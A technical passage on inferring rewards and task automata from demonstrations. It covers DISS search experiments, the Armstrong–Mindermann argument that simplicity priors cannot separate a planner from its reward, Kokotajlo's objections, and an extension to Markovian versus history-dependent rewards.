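DISS's advantage over listing is much smaller in seconds than in iterations, at least for the whole task. Nearly all the time goes into computing planners, which took 4 to 10 seconds per automaton in a later version, *Surprise-Guided Search for Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021). In that version, with a strong preference for the most surprising points, DISS typically needed one or two iterations for the remaining rule, compared with 13 for listing. It needed 10 to 30 iterations for the whole task.

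This is good evidence that surprising choices are useful for deciding which automata to try. It is weaker evidence for the objective itself, because the experiments cover one task on one grid and mainly measure how quickly each method reaches low energy.

### What the demonstrations left open

In both experiments, the best automaton included the rule that a wet robot must dry off before charging. The automata differed from the true one mainly in whether they accepted trips that continued after the robot had charged. Because of the layout and the 15-step horizon, trips effectively ended at the leftmost charger, so the planner predicted nearly the same behavior whatever the automaton required afterward. Many of these automata had exactly the same energy, so the length penalty didn't separate them either.

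Vazquez-Chanlatte regards this as a basic limit of demonstrations. For instance, nobody can learn that a robot avoids lava by watching it move around a grid that has no lava.

As with the formula-based method, the demonstration in which a dry robot charges without visiting the drying tile also matters. Without that demonstration, "visit the drying tile, then charge, and never touch lava" would be a serious rival to the drying rule, because it needs two fewer transitions and is therefore 14 bits shorter.

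### What θ decides

The later versions apply θ to size instead of surprise, so the energy becomes θ · size + h, with θ = 1/50. This is equivalent to giving surprise a weight of 50 in the original formula, where the first experiments used 1. The later versions also measure size by the length of the binary code instead of the number of transitions.

Together, these choices determine how much evidence the observer needs before adding memory. The table compares "reach a charger and avoid lava", which requires no memory of water, with the full task. The last column shows how many times more probable the demonstrations must be under the full task for it to have the lower energy.

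| Weighting | Extra penalty for the drying rule | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal two-part code | 21 bits | About 2.1 million |
| First version | 3 transitions | About 20 |
| Later versions | 21 bits × 1/50 | About 1.5 |

Suppose a wet robot's turn toward the drying tile has probability 0.1 under the task without memory and nearly 1 under the drying rule. Each demonstration of the turn then favors the drying rule by about 10 to 1. The literal code needs seven such demonstrations before it selects the drying rule, the first version needs two, and the later versions need one. If the demonstrations are equally probable under both tasks, the task without memory is selected at any positive weight on size.

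In Vazquez-Chanlatte's later formula, θ makes the units of the two terms comparable and sets a geometric prior over sizes with mean 1/θ. Vazquez-Chanlatte advises choosing 1/θ larger than the length of a "large" task. The value of 50 reflects a belief that the task takes not much more than 50 nats to describe (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The true automaton takes about 40, so whoever chose this value already had a good idea of how long the answer would be.

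Another problem with the prior interpretation is that the weights add up to infinity at θ = 1/50, so they can't be prior probabilities. The formula gives each automaton the weight exp(−θ · size), and the number of automata grows much faster with size than these weights shrink. The first version's weights have the same problem, but those of the literal code don't. The search can still run, because it only compares the energies of individual automata.

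Vazquez-Chanlatte warns that minimizing surprise alone could produce huge automata that fit the demonstrations too closely. DISS avoids this despite the weak penalty, largely because the SAT solver lists small automata first, so the search never scores a long one unless the labels have ruled out most of the shorter ones. Much of the preference for simplicity therefore comes from the search procedure and would remain even if θ were zero.

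### Priors outside the formula

DISS further restricts the tasks by deleting the plain white tiles from the labeled trips and then merging repeated colors, so "water, water, plain, drying" becomes "water, drying". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues introduced these changes because the alternatives to DISS did not work well without them.

These changes act as a strong prior against counting. No label can distinguish one step on the charger from three, so the solver has no reason to add nodes that count steps. Shehab and colleagues' optional condition on repeated labels has a similar effect. Deleting the plain tiles goes further because it also merges two visits to water that have only plain tiles between them. An observer who treated the kitchen the same way could never learn the lamp reward, which depends on the number of visits. U includes no penalty for these changes.

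The thesis describes another such prior. If some colors appear only in trips labeled as failures, the sampler returns an automaton that rejects every trip containing them. A permanent failure node needs a transition from each of the other nodes, so a search that starts with the fewest transitions would otherwise reach such automata late. This makes "never touch lava" easy to find, but it would also forbid a color that appeared only in failures by chance.

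### Later work

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a task as a set of small automata that must all accept a trip, instead of as a single automaton. The length of a task is roughly the sum of the lengths of its parts. On the same grid, this version of DISS found the demonstrated task exactly, whereas the single automaton from the earlier work allowed something that the task forbids. The running time and the number of labels needed were similar. People naturally describe the recharging task as several separate rules, which suits this language, so the result may not carry over to tasks that don't divide this way.

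Dividing a task also makes "smallest" ambiguous. A pair of automata with three nodes each is neither larger nor smaller than a pair with two and four nodes, so Lauffer and colleagues return every solution that no other beats on all sizes. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) adds a criterion that favors decompositions with fewer states.

Other work gets information from sources besides demonstrations. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023), a robot learns one rule of its task by asking a user whether examples are acceptable and which of two examples is better. In *L\*LM* (2024), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues give a language model a written description of the recharging task and let DISS query it about whether particular color sequences are acceptable. The model can answer yes,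 no or unsure.

The original method does not ask these questions, and none of its runs found an automaton with energy as low as the true one's before reaching the iteration limit. The search was therefore at fault, rather than the objective. With questions, many runs found exactly the true automaton, and others found variants almost indistinguishable from it on this grid. Allowing "unsure" also helped, because a model forced to answer yes or no gave unfounded answers that added unnecessary features to the automaton.

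Even when the description contained every rule, DISS needed 5 to 15 iterations with the demonstrations to find a good automaton. When the description left out the drying rule, the version that limited its queries to sequences on which the remaining small automata disagreed did nearly as well, because the demonstrations supplied the missing rule.

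## Why simplicity cannot separate a planner from its reward

Nearly every method so far has assumed a known planner, usually Boltzmann or maximum-entropy. Nobody knows the planners of people or animals in such detail, and people's mistakes are often systematic rather than random. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could infer the planner and the reward together by preferring the simplest pair that explains the behavior. They conclude that this would not work, but they prove only part of that claim and conjecture the rest. Most of the disagreement is about the conjecture.

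The setup assumes that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches. This makes the task as easy as possible. More recordings of the agent can't help, because the observer can already predict every action. Policies are deterministic, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward R and outputs a policy, so a decomposition of the policy π is any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. The state may include the whole history, so the setup also covers agents with memory.

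### Any reward can explain any policy

For every reward R and every policy π, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p ignore the reward and always output π. The recharging robot could therefore love lava and have such a bad planner that it drives to the charger every time. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. It has no value until the observer chooses a prior P(p).

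Observing the agent in a second environment can resolve some of the ambiguity about rewards when the planner is known. It may not help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward can output any policy in the second environment too.

An observer who wants to help the agent can't rely on a cautious policy either. The *regret* of a policy under a reward is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward. This is because, for any reward R, a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Suppose a helper must choose between two buttons, one worth 1 and the other −1. Pressing the wrong one gives a regret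 of 2. Flipping a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever button is the good one, and no other choice has a lower worst-case regret.

A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought that this step added little to the 2017 theorem, and that the important new result was about simplicity. Researchers usually get around theorems like this one, called *no-free-lunch theorems*, by assuming that simple hypotheses are more probable. A planner that turns a reward for lava into careful charging only has to contain the policy, so it is simpler than it sounds.

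### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann define three decompositions that copy the policy into the planner or the reward:

- The *indifferent planner* outputs π for every reward. Its reward is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward, R_π, is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for every other action.
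- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward is −R_π.

Under the indifferent decomposition, the recharging robot follows a script and wants nothing. Under the greedy one, it wants to make exactly the moves it makes, as in the earlier Markovian explanation that used a table of its usual moves. Under the anti-greedy one, it dislikes each of its moves and makes them because it always picks the worst option. A helper who believed the anti-greedy decomposition would try to get the robot to do anything else.

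The same reversal works for any planner p and reward R that produce a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The negated planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R) for every reward R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the negated planner with the negated reward produces the same policy.

### How short the degenerate decompositions are

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Suppose someone has a program for any decomposition of π. A slightly longer program can run it, recover π and put π into a degenerate decomposition. This requires six basic operations:

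1. Attach the zero reward to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward.
3. Apply a planner to its reward to get the policy.
4. Negate both the planner and the reward.
5. Turn a policy into its indifferent planner.
6. Turn a policy π into the reward R_π.

Operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, convert any decomposition into the indifferent one. Operations 3, 6 and 2 convert it into the greedy one, and adding operation 4 gives the anti-greedy one. Operation 4 alone reverses the original pair. All six should be short in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop over the actions that keeps the one with the highest reward so far.

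A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these four conversions ever raises the complexity of a pair by more than c bits. The main result follows from this definition. Let m be the complexity of the simplest decomposition of π. Converting it gives each degenerate decomposition a complexity of at most m + c. Since m is the minimum, all three are within c bits of it.

The result for negated pairs follows from operation 4. The pair (−p, −R) is at most c bits more complex than (p, R). Negating it again restores the original pair, so the same bound holds in reverse, and the two complexities differ by at most c bits.

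Armstrong's earlier proof, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, also covers a fully rational planner with a reward fitted to the policy. In that proof, the added complexity is at most a constant that doesn't depend on the original pair.

The argument depends heavily on c being small. Any general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, because each conversion is a fixed program. The rigged language mentioned earlier, which reserves "0" for a favorite hypothesis, would need a very large c. Without a limit on c, the observer could justify almost any preference as a preference for simplicity. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) proves that for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them nonzero probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. The reviewer of the draft asked for an upper bound on c. The published version by Armstrong and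 Mindermann has no such bound and requires only a c that "we feel is intuitively low enough".

### Why being close to the minimum is not enough

The proofs don't establish how complex the sensible decomposition is, the one that fits human judgments about what the agent wants and where it goes wrong. The following table uses invented numbers, with c = 20 and a minimum complexity of 10,000 bits. Both columns are consistent with everything proved so far.

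| Decomposition | If the sensible one is complex | If the sensible one is simplest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 10,500 | 10,000 |
| Sensible, with both parts negated | 10,480 to 10,520 | 10,000 to 10,020 |
| Each degenerate one | 10,000 to 10,020 | 10,000 to 10,020 |

If each extra bit halves the prior probability, each degenerate decomposition in the middle column is at least 2⁴⁸⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. In the last column, the sensible decomposition could be about a million times as probable as any rival, or no more probable than they are. A simplicity prior might therefore work well even though the theorem is true.

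A simplicity prior may fail to rule out the negated planner-reward pair, whether the reward is Markovian or history-dependent, because negating both parts may take very few bits and can even save some. For example, suppose a robot takes the shortest route to its charger. One explanation is that its planner maximizes total reward, and its reward is minus the distance traveled. The reversed explanation is that its planner minimizes total reward, and its reward is the distance. In a language where both searches are equally short to describe, the reversed explanation is shorter by one minus sign, even though it implies that the robot prefers long trips and plans so badly that it takes the shortest one.

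### The conjecture about the sensible decomposition

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the middle column is closer to the truth, meaning that the sensible decomposition of human behavior is well above the minimum complexity. Their arguments are mostly qualitative. A formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem, because an observer could then search for the decomposition that satisfied it.

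The conjecture rests partly on how detailed human biases are. In one cited experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. This effect, called anchoring, seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition has to specify exactly how far each such choice falls short of what the person wants. The degenerate decompositions need no such detail, because the agent never falls short under the indifferent and greedy ones and loses exactly 1 at every step under the anti-greedy one.

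For the argument to work, the sensible decomposition must contain a lot of information that the policy lacks. Detail alone isn't enough, because the policy already includes every anchored price that a person would pay. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* shows where the extra information could come from. In its example, a buyer values milk chocolate at €40 and dark chocolate at €30. Before each bid, an announcer mentions either 60, which raises the bid by €10, or 0, which lowers it by €10. The buyer therefore bids €50 or €30 for milk chocolate, and €40 or €20 for dark.

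This may be anchoring, or the buyer may enjoy naming a price close to a number just mentioned. The buyer might also prefer dark chocolate, but bid €10 more for anything described as "sweet" and €10 less for anything described as "sour". That reaction to the words could be a bias or a real source of enjoyment. Combining these possibilities gives six decompositions with identical bids, so choosing one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits in addition to those that describe the policy. Resolving ten independent ambiguities of this size would take about 26 bits.

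An experimenter could let the buyer choose which number is announced. A buyer who enjoys bidding close to the announced number should choose 0 and bid low, while one who knows about the anchoring bias might choose the chocolate's true value to cancel it. But if the buyer chooses the true value, an observer can still avoid assuming a bias by adding another term to the reward. This term seems contrived to people because they already assume that buyers want money and are fairly good at keeping it.

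Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgments about rationality vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that matches someone's judgments therefore also contains information about that person, though the amount may be small. If a thousand views of rationality were in circulation, picking one would take only about ten bits.

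Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behavior, without success. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative, though not a proof.

### Counting computation time

The greedy decomposition is short but slow. To choose one action, the planner looks up the reward of every action, and each time R_π has to run the policy again. A measure that also counts running time might therefore exclude it. In their appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures:

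Kt = l(p) + l(R) + log t

KT = l(p) + l(R) + t

Here l is the length of a program, and t is the time it takes to compute the policy from the planner and the reward. Each measure uses the pair of programs with the lowest total.

The indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so neither measure penalizes it significantly. With four possible moves, the greedy planner runs the policy four times. The three extra runs add only about 2 bits to Kt, if the logarithm is to base 2, but they add about 3,000 to KT if the policy takes a thousand steps to run.

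Armstrong and Mindermann remove this penalty by letting the planner read the reward's source code. Their modified greedy planner checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs the policy once and takes the action the policy outputs. For any other reward, it behaves like the ordinary greedy planner. All three degenerate decompositions are then close to the minimum under both measures, although the proof is only a sketch.

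Penalizing only the reward's complexity or only the planner's doesn't help, because the indifferent decomposition has the simplest possible reward and the greedy one has a very simple planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three decompositions. But an observer could then use the indifferent decomposition in some states and the greedy one in the rest, dividing the complexity between reward and planner in any proportion.

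Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that no form of simplicity seems to be enough. According to the editor's note on Armstrong's earlier post, however, the proof there is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every complexity penalty. For example, a prior over a small set of formulas may not include R_π at all, but then the choice of formulas, rather than a preference for short ones, excludes it.

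### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, replied that Occam's razor may be enough. He accepts the proofs but argues that nothing rules out the case in the table's last column, where the sensible decomposition is the simplest way to generate the policy. In that case, the shortest program for a degenerate decomposition may run the sensible planner on the sensible reward and then repackage the result. A search that starts with the shortest programs would then find the sensible decomposition first.

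On this view, the detail in human biases proves little, because the sensible decomposition can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behavior, which is itself very complex. The decomposition contains more information than the policy, but that does not necessarily make it more complex. Every way of generating a policy, even the simplest, contains information that the policy lacks.

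Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one, which stands for the list of biases. The file with both pictures must be larger, unless there is a simple way to derive the second picture from the first. Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong was assuming the point in dispute. Armstrong agreed that a simple derivation might exist, but said that nobody having found one was evidence against it.

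The failure of philosophers and economists to find the sensible decomposition is weak evidence against Kokotajlo's hypothesis, because they would probably have failed whether or not it is true. If it is true, there is a short recipe for the decomposition: find the shortest program that generates the policy, and read off the planner and the reward. But nobody could follow this recipe, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case and nobody has a complete record of a human policy.

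Kokotajlo also argues that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, much as the observer explains a policy by a planner and a reward. One degenerate explanation starts with a void and has a law that lists everything that will happen. Another puts the whole list into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. The true laws are complicated and contain information about what would have happened under other conditions, and physicists haven't finished finding them. If such arguments were sound, they would show that Occam's razor can't identify the laws of nature either. Kokotajlo allows that this may be true, but expects most philosophers of science, including those who already accept the conclusion, to find the argument weak.

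Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy. With unlimited data and computing power, they could finish that task. The observer would then know the whole policy but would still have to divide it into a planner and a reward. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and they need the right laws for that even if they already know every actual event.

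Another participant gave a stronger reply, that the universe may really run on simple laws, but it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads that drove everything they did. Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires the simplest program for human behavior to contain a planner and a reward that people would recognize. Kokotajlo doubts this, and expects such a program to have many parts, with no obvious way to decide which count as the reward. Kokotajlo therefore objects to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, but suspects that their conclusion is right.

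Armstrong regards the division into planner and reward as a way of looking at an agent, not a natural fact about it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops a mathematical account of treating a system as if it were an agent, and likewise notes that there are generally many ways to do this for the same system.

Kokotajlo and Armstrong also disagreed about the negated pair. Kokotajlo argued that if simplicity can't separate a decomposition from its negative, it can't separate any theory from a version with two changes that cancel out. Armstrong replied that Occam's razor does work elsewhere, so this problem must be different. One difference is that two canceling changes to a physical theory leave its predictions the same, and the predictions are usually what matters. Here the observer wants to know only the reward, which the negated pair reverses. If the reversed version takes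 three extra bits, the odds against it are just 8 to 1, which is little protection against doing the opposite of what someone wants.

Another suggestion was to use what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising instead of watching TV". Armstrong pointed out that speaking is also an action, and that the observer has to know whether the speaker is telling the truth. The complete policy already includes everything a person would say, and every degenerate decomposition reproduces those statements exactly.

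### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The observer can't learn these from behavior alone. Assuming a Boltzmann planner is one example. People often agree about what others want and when those others are making a mistake. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share such assumptions.

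Excluding the three degenerate decompositions is not enough. In the discussion of Armstrong's earlier post, a commenter proposed using obvious examples to rule out wrong rewards. Someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich presumably didn't want to be stabbed, which counts against the reversed reward. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong reward is easy to reject, but argued that many others are simpler than the right one. Adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing out the right reward by hand.

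However, a normative assumption can be much simpler than the reward it identifies if it specifies where to find that reward. Armstrong gives the example of an agent whose code is available. The assumption is a program that searches the code for a component that turns histories into numbers, a second component that uses the first to choose actions, and a guarantee that the agent always acts this way. If the program finds all three, it returns the first component as the reward. Otherwise, it returns zero. With invented numbers, a 2,000-bit search program could find a million-bit reward because those bits are already in the agent's code. No program can make this check correctly for every possible agent, but one could do so for many.

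Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how looking inside an agent can help identify its reward. Alice has a very strong hand and calls, although Bob has been betting with great confidence. She may want his money and expect, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. Within this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. An observer could tell them apart by checking whether Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior, but would still have to assume that the variable labeled as that chance really represents it.

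Even knowing an agent's full algorithm may not be enough to separate its planner from its reward. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button, switches to another when an outsider presses a third button, X, and switches back when the outsider presses X again. The same algorithm is compatible with three interpretations. Pressing X might override what the agent wants, it might free the agent to do what it wanted all along, or the agent might be rational throughout, with a reward that depends on whether X has been pressed an even or odd number of times.

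The search program would return zero for a human brain, because the brain has no neatly separated components of this kind. Armstrong hopes a more elaborate assumption will work for people, and sees no reason it must be as complex as human preferences. One suggestion is to take an AI that already understands human concepts and have it treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

Later theoretical work also starts from assumptions about the planner, and stronger assumptions let an observer learn more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret per step shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn which actions are best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better they are. If the observer assumes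 a Boltzmann planner whose estimates converge to the truth, it can also recover the actions' values, up to a normalization.

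## Whether the impossibility covers the choice between Markovian and history-dependent rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for policies and rewards that depend only on the current state. In a footnote, they add that they chose this setting for convenience and that it also covers agents with memory, for example by "encoding the whole history in the state".

If the recharging robot's state is a complete record of its trip so far instead of its current tile, a policy assigns an action to each record, and a reward scores each action after each record. The proofs don't depend on what a state contains, so the degenerate decompositions are still close to the minimum complexity. Simplicity therefore can't separate the planner from the reward of an agent with memory either.

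But the footnote doesn't settle whether the reward depends on the history. If the state includes the history, every reward is Markovian. To distinguish Markovian from history-dependent rewards, the observer has to keep the tile as the state and let the policy, the planner and the reward each depend on the history.

### One decomposition in each class

Let R(h, a) be the reward for action a after history h. Every decomposition of a policy into a planner and a reward belongs to one of two classes, depending on whether the reward is Markovian or history-dependent. Both classes allow any planner. Armstrong and Mindermann don't compare the classes, but their construction limits how much the simplest members of each can differ in complexity. The following argument extends their proof and is not a published theorem.

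Suppose the robot's policy uses the history, so that on some tile the robot turns toward the dryer when wet and toward the charger when dry. The indifferent planner is paired with a reward of zero, which is Markovian. The greedy planner needs the copying reward R_π, which is history-dependent because on that tile it favors the dryer after some histories and the charger after others.

Let m be the complexity of the simplest decomposition, whether its reward is Markovian or history-dependent, and let c be the most complexity that the conversions in the original proof can add. Each class contains a decomposition with complexity at most m + c, so the simplest members of the two classes differ in complexity by at most c bits.

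If the policy needs no memory, the copying reward is Markovian too, so the argument needs a different history-dependent reward. The indifferent planner ignores its reward, so any short history-dependent reward will work. One candidate is a reward of 1 on every even-numbered step. But if every move takes the robot to a neighboring tile and all trips start from the same place, the tiles alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the current tile determines whether the step number is even and the reward is Markovian. This reward also gives all trips of the same length the same return, so it hardly counts as a preference.

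A reward of 1 for repeating the previous move avoids both problems. If using it instead of the zero reward adds d bits, the simplest members of the two classes differ in complexity by at most c + d bits. Neither c nor d depends on the policy.

This limit can eliminate very large gaps. For the robot that visits ten rooms, the formula took 116 bits and the table of usual moves took 200. On a floor of 10,000 tiles, the formula would still take 116 bits, but the table would take 20,000. But if the observer can choose the planner freely, there is a much shorter Markovian explanation. It pairs a reward of zero with a planner that contains the formula, works out the best route for it and ignores whatever reward it receives. This explanation needs the same formula and route-finding program as the history-dependent one, plus a short instruction to ignore the input.

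### What the argument assumes

The main assumption is that a planner can use the history even when the reward doesn't. An observer could instead require planners to turn every Markovian reward into a memoryless policy. No Markovian reward could then explain a robot that acts differently on the same tile when wet and when dry, so the observer would not need simplicity to choose between the two kinds of reward.

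The language must also be able to describe planners, and the conversions between decompositions must be short when rewards are functions of histories. Ordinary programming languages should meet both conditions. A prior over temporal-logic formulas or reward machines fails the first because it covers only rewards.

The simplicity prior must also penalize both the planner and the reward. If the planner can vary but the prior penalizes only the reward, the zero reward always ranks first, so every agent appears to have a Markovian reward. If the prior penalizes only the planner, the greedy planner ranks about as high as any other, and its reward depends on history exactly when the policy does. Topper and colleagues place their prior on the reward machine alone, which makes sense because their planner is fixed.

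Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, but the extension also works with limited recordings. Any decomposition in one class has a counterpart in the other that produces the same policy and is at most c + d bits longer. Because their policies are the same, both assign the same probability to every recording. The best two-part scores in the two classes, which add the description length to the surprise of the recordings, therefore differ by at most c + d bits.

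Further recordings can't change the odds between two such decompositions. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove the same for two models of an environment that agree on everything the agent's current policy can produce. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze can wait or run. In one model the maze's state records an early cue, and in the other it doesn't, but the difference shows only if the agent runs. An agent that always waits visits both states that record the cue and still learns nothing about which model is right.

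Murjani and Patel's agent can resolve the ambiguity by running, but such an experiment can't help an observer choose between two decompositions of the same policy, because the policy already specifies what the agent would do in every situation.

The extension doesn't rely on the conjecture that the sensible decomposition is complex. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and the sensible decomposition is the simplest, the other class still contains a decomposition within c + d bits of it.

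### Adding up the probability of each class

The comparison so far covers only the simplest member of each class. Bayesian evidence sums over all the members, which can give a different result. Suppose the Markovian class had one explanation of 100 bits and the history-dependent class had 2²⁰ (about a million) explanations of 110 bits each. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the history-dependent class would have 1,024 times the total probability.

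With Kolmogorov complexity, the totals can't differ by more than a constant factor either. For simplicity, we assume that trips have a maximum length and rewards take finitely many values, so every planner is an enormous but finite table. We also assume that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the prior probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

1. A program that outputs a decomposition becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The total probability of all decompositions of a policy is therefore at most a constant times the total probability of all programs for that policy.
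2. Leonid Levin's coding theorem states that the total probability of all programs for an object is at most a constant times the probability of the shortest one.
3. Each class contains a decomposition that is only a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for the policy.

The total for each class is therefore within a constant factor of the same number. In the example, if a million 110-bit programs produced the same policy, that policy would also have a program of about 90 bits. The indifferent planner could use that program, which would give the Markovian class an explanation much shorter than 100 bits.

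The constant for totals may be larger than c + d and would be hard to calculate. Other priors don't have this guarantee. On a grid of 64 tiles with four moves, there are 2²⁵⁶ Markovian rewards with values of 0 or 1. If the reward may also depend on which of the four moves came before, there are 2¹⁰²⁴. A uniform prior over the larger set gives the Markovian rewards a combined probability of 2⁻⁷⁶⁸, because there are so few of them. The observer can avoid this by first choosing a prior probability for each class.

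### When the planner is known

Knowing the planner changes the result considerably. For a maximum-entropy planner, a lemma by Shehab and colleagues implies that different action probabilities on the same tile rule out every Markovian reward, including the zero reward, which remains possible when the planner is unknown.

However, behavior can't rule out history-dependent rewards in the same way. Even with this planner, behavior determines the reward only up to potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also explains. If we treat histories as states, the potential can depend on the history too.

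For example, let the potential be 1 while the robot is wet and 0 while it is dry. Shaping then adds γ to the reward when the robot gets wet, subtracts 1 − γ for each further step it stays wet, and subtracts 1 when it dries off. These amounts cancel exactly after discounting. Adding them to any Markovian reward produces a history-dependent reward that leads to the same behavior.

If the planner is known, behavior can therefore refute the claim that a reward is Markovian, but never the claim that it depends on history. The shaped reward needs a definition of wetness that doesn't improve the fit, so a simplicity prior favors the shorter reward without it.

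### Three places for the same memory

The indifferent planner is an extreme case, but more realistic agents can also have memory outside their rewards. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a lane, or shipping route, for one period after each late delivery on it. (To avoid confusion, the person is called a dispatcher here.) Suppose an on-time shipment on the lane is worth 10 and a late one is worth 0, while a detour is always worth 7. The state doesn't record whether the last delivery was late. At least three explanations fit the dispatcher's behavior:

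- **Reward.** Each shipment on the lane has a 10 percent chance of being late. Using the lane right after a late delivery also has a penalty of 5, because the customer has just complained. The lane is then worth 9 on average in normal periods but only 4 after a late delivery.
- **Beliefs.** There is no penalty, but the dispatcher believes that a late delivery is a sign of hidden congestion, which raises the chance of another delay to 60 percent for one period. The lane is again worth 9 in normal periods and 4 after a late delivery.
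- **Planner.** There is no penalty, and the dispatcher believes that the chance of delay is always 10 percent. The lane is worth 9 even after a late delivery, but the dispatcher has a habit of switching once after a bad experience.

In all three cases, the dispatcher normally uses the lane and takes the detour for one period after a late delivery. Taking later shipments into account doesn't change these choices. Only the first explanation has a history-dependent reward, but all three must record whether the last delivery was late. The lengths of their descriptions may therefore differ only because they use this bit differently.

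The dispatcher's records can't test the belief in congestion. As Murjani and Patel point out, models with and without persistent lateness make the same predictions about every shipment that this rule sends. A single shipment on the lane right after a late delivery would provide evidence about whether lateness persists, but not about whether the dispatcher believes it does. Economists often connect the two by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that agents' beliefs match the actual probabilities. If lateness turned out not to persist, this assumption would rule out the explanation based on beliefs, but the observer would still have to choose between the penalty and the habit.

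If lateness does persist, some of the memory is in the world itself. Murjani and Patel distinguish reward machines, in which only the reward depends on the history, from *regular decision processes*, in which the next observation also depends on the history through a finite automaton. In such a world, an agent with a Markovian reward and correct beliefs can have good reason to act differently in the same state.

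The trade-off between rewards and beliefs is a problem even without memory. Rawat and Rust compare the number of free values in a policy with the number in the discount factor, reward and beliefs that might explain it. For a grid of 64 tiles with four moves, their formulas give 192 for the policy and 16,577 for the explanation. They also describe a study that assumed the reward and inferred the beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so economists could use their choices of serve direction to infer how they thought each direction affected their chances. The economists also had to make assumptions about the form of those beliefs.

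Several studies suggest that memory outside the reward is common in people. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi studied shoppers who were more likely to buy a brand they had bought before, in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (2010). Neither differences between shoppers' tastes nor changes in tastes over time fully explained this. The remaining explanations they considered were loyalty, which changes what the shopper prefers, and search and learning, which involve what the shopper knows.

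People may also repeat earlier choices out of habit, regardless of how those choices turned out, as Sugawara and Katahira (2021) point out in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*. Researchers who use a model that leaves this out can wrongly conclude that people learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes.

People also commit to plans. In the experiments in *Intention beyond Desire*, people stuck with a plan despite setbacks and avoided paths that might tempt them to change it. According to the model in *Building momentum*, people persist too long with a goal because they estimate its future value partly by extrapolating from its recent progress. In simulations, this method lost little reward when a goal's prospects changed gradually. These studies make it hard to justify a general assumption that human planners have no memory.

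### How much a constant can decide

One objection to the extension is that a constant difference can still be decisive. If c + d is 20 bits, a simplicity prior could favor one class by up to a million to 1, odds that would satisfy many observers. At the junction, a reward with memory gains about 0.53 bits per visit over a Markovian reward with a Boltzmann planner, so it would gain 20 bits in about 38 visits. After that, a Markovian reward with memory in the planner could do better than the one with a Boltzmann planner, and the odds between the classes would stop rising.

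This is a good objection to the claim that simplicity can never give a clear answer, but c + d is only an upper limit on the difference. The actual difference could be zero or favor the other class, and a change of language could reverse it. It also doesn't help that 20 bits is tiny compared with a policy of 10,000 bits, because both explanations have to describe the policy, so its length cancels out.

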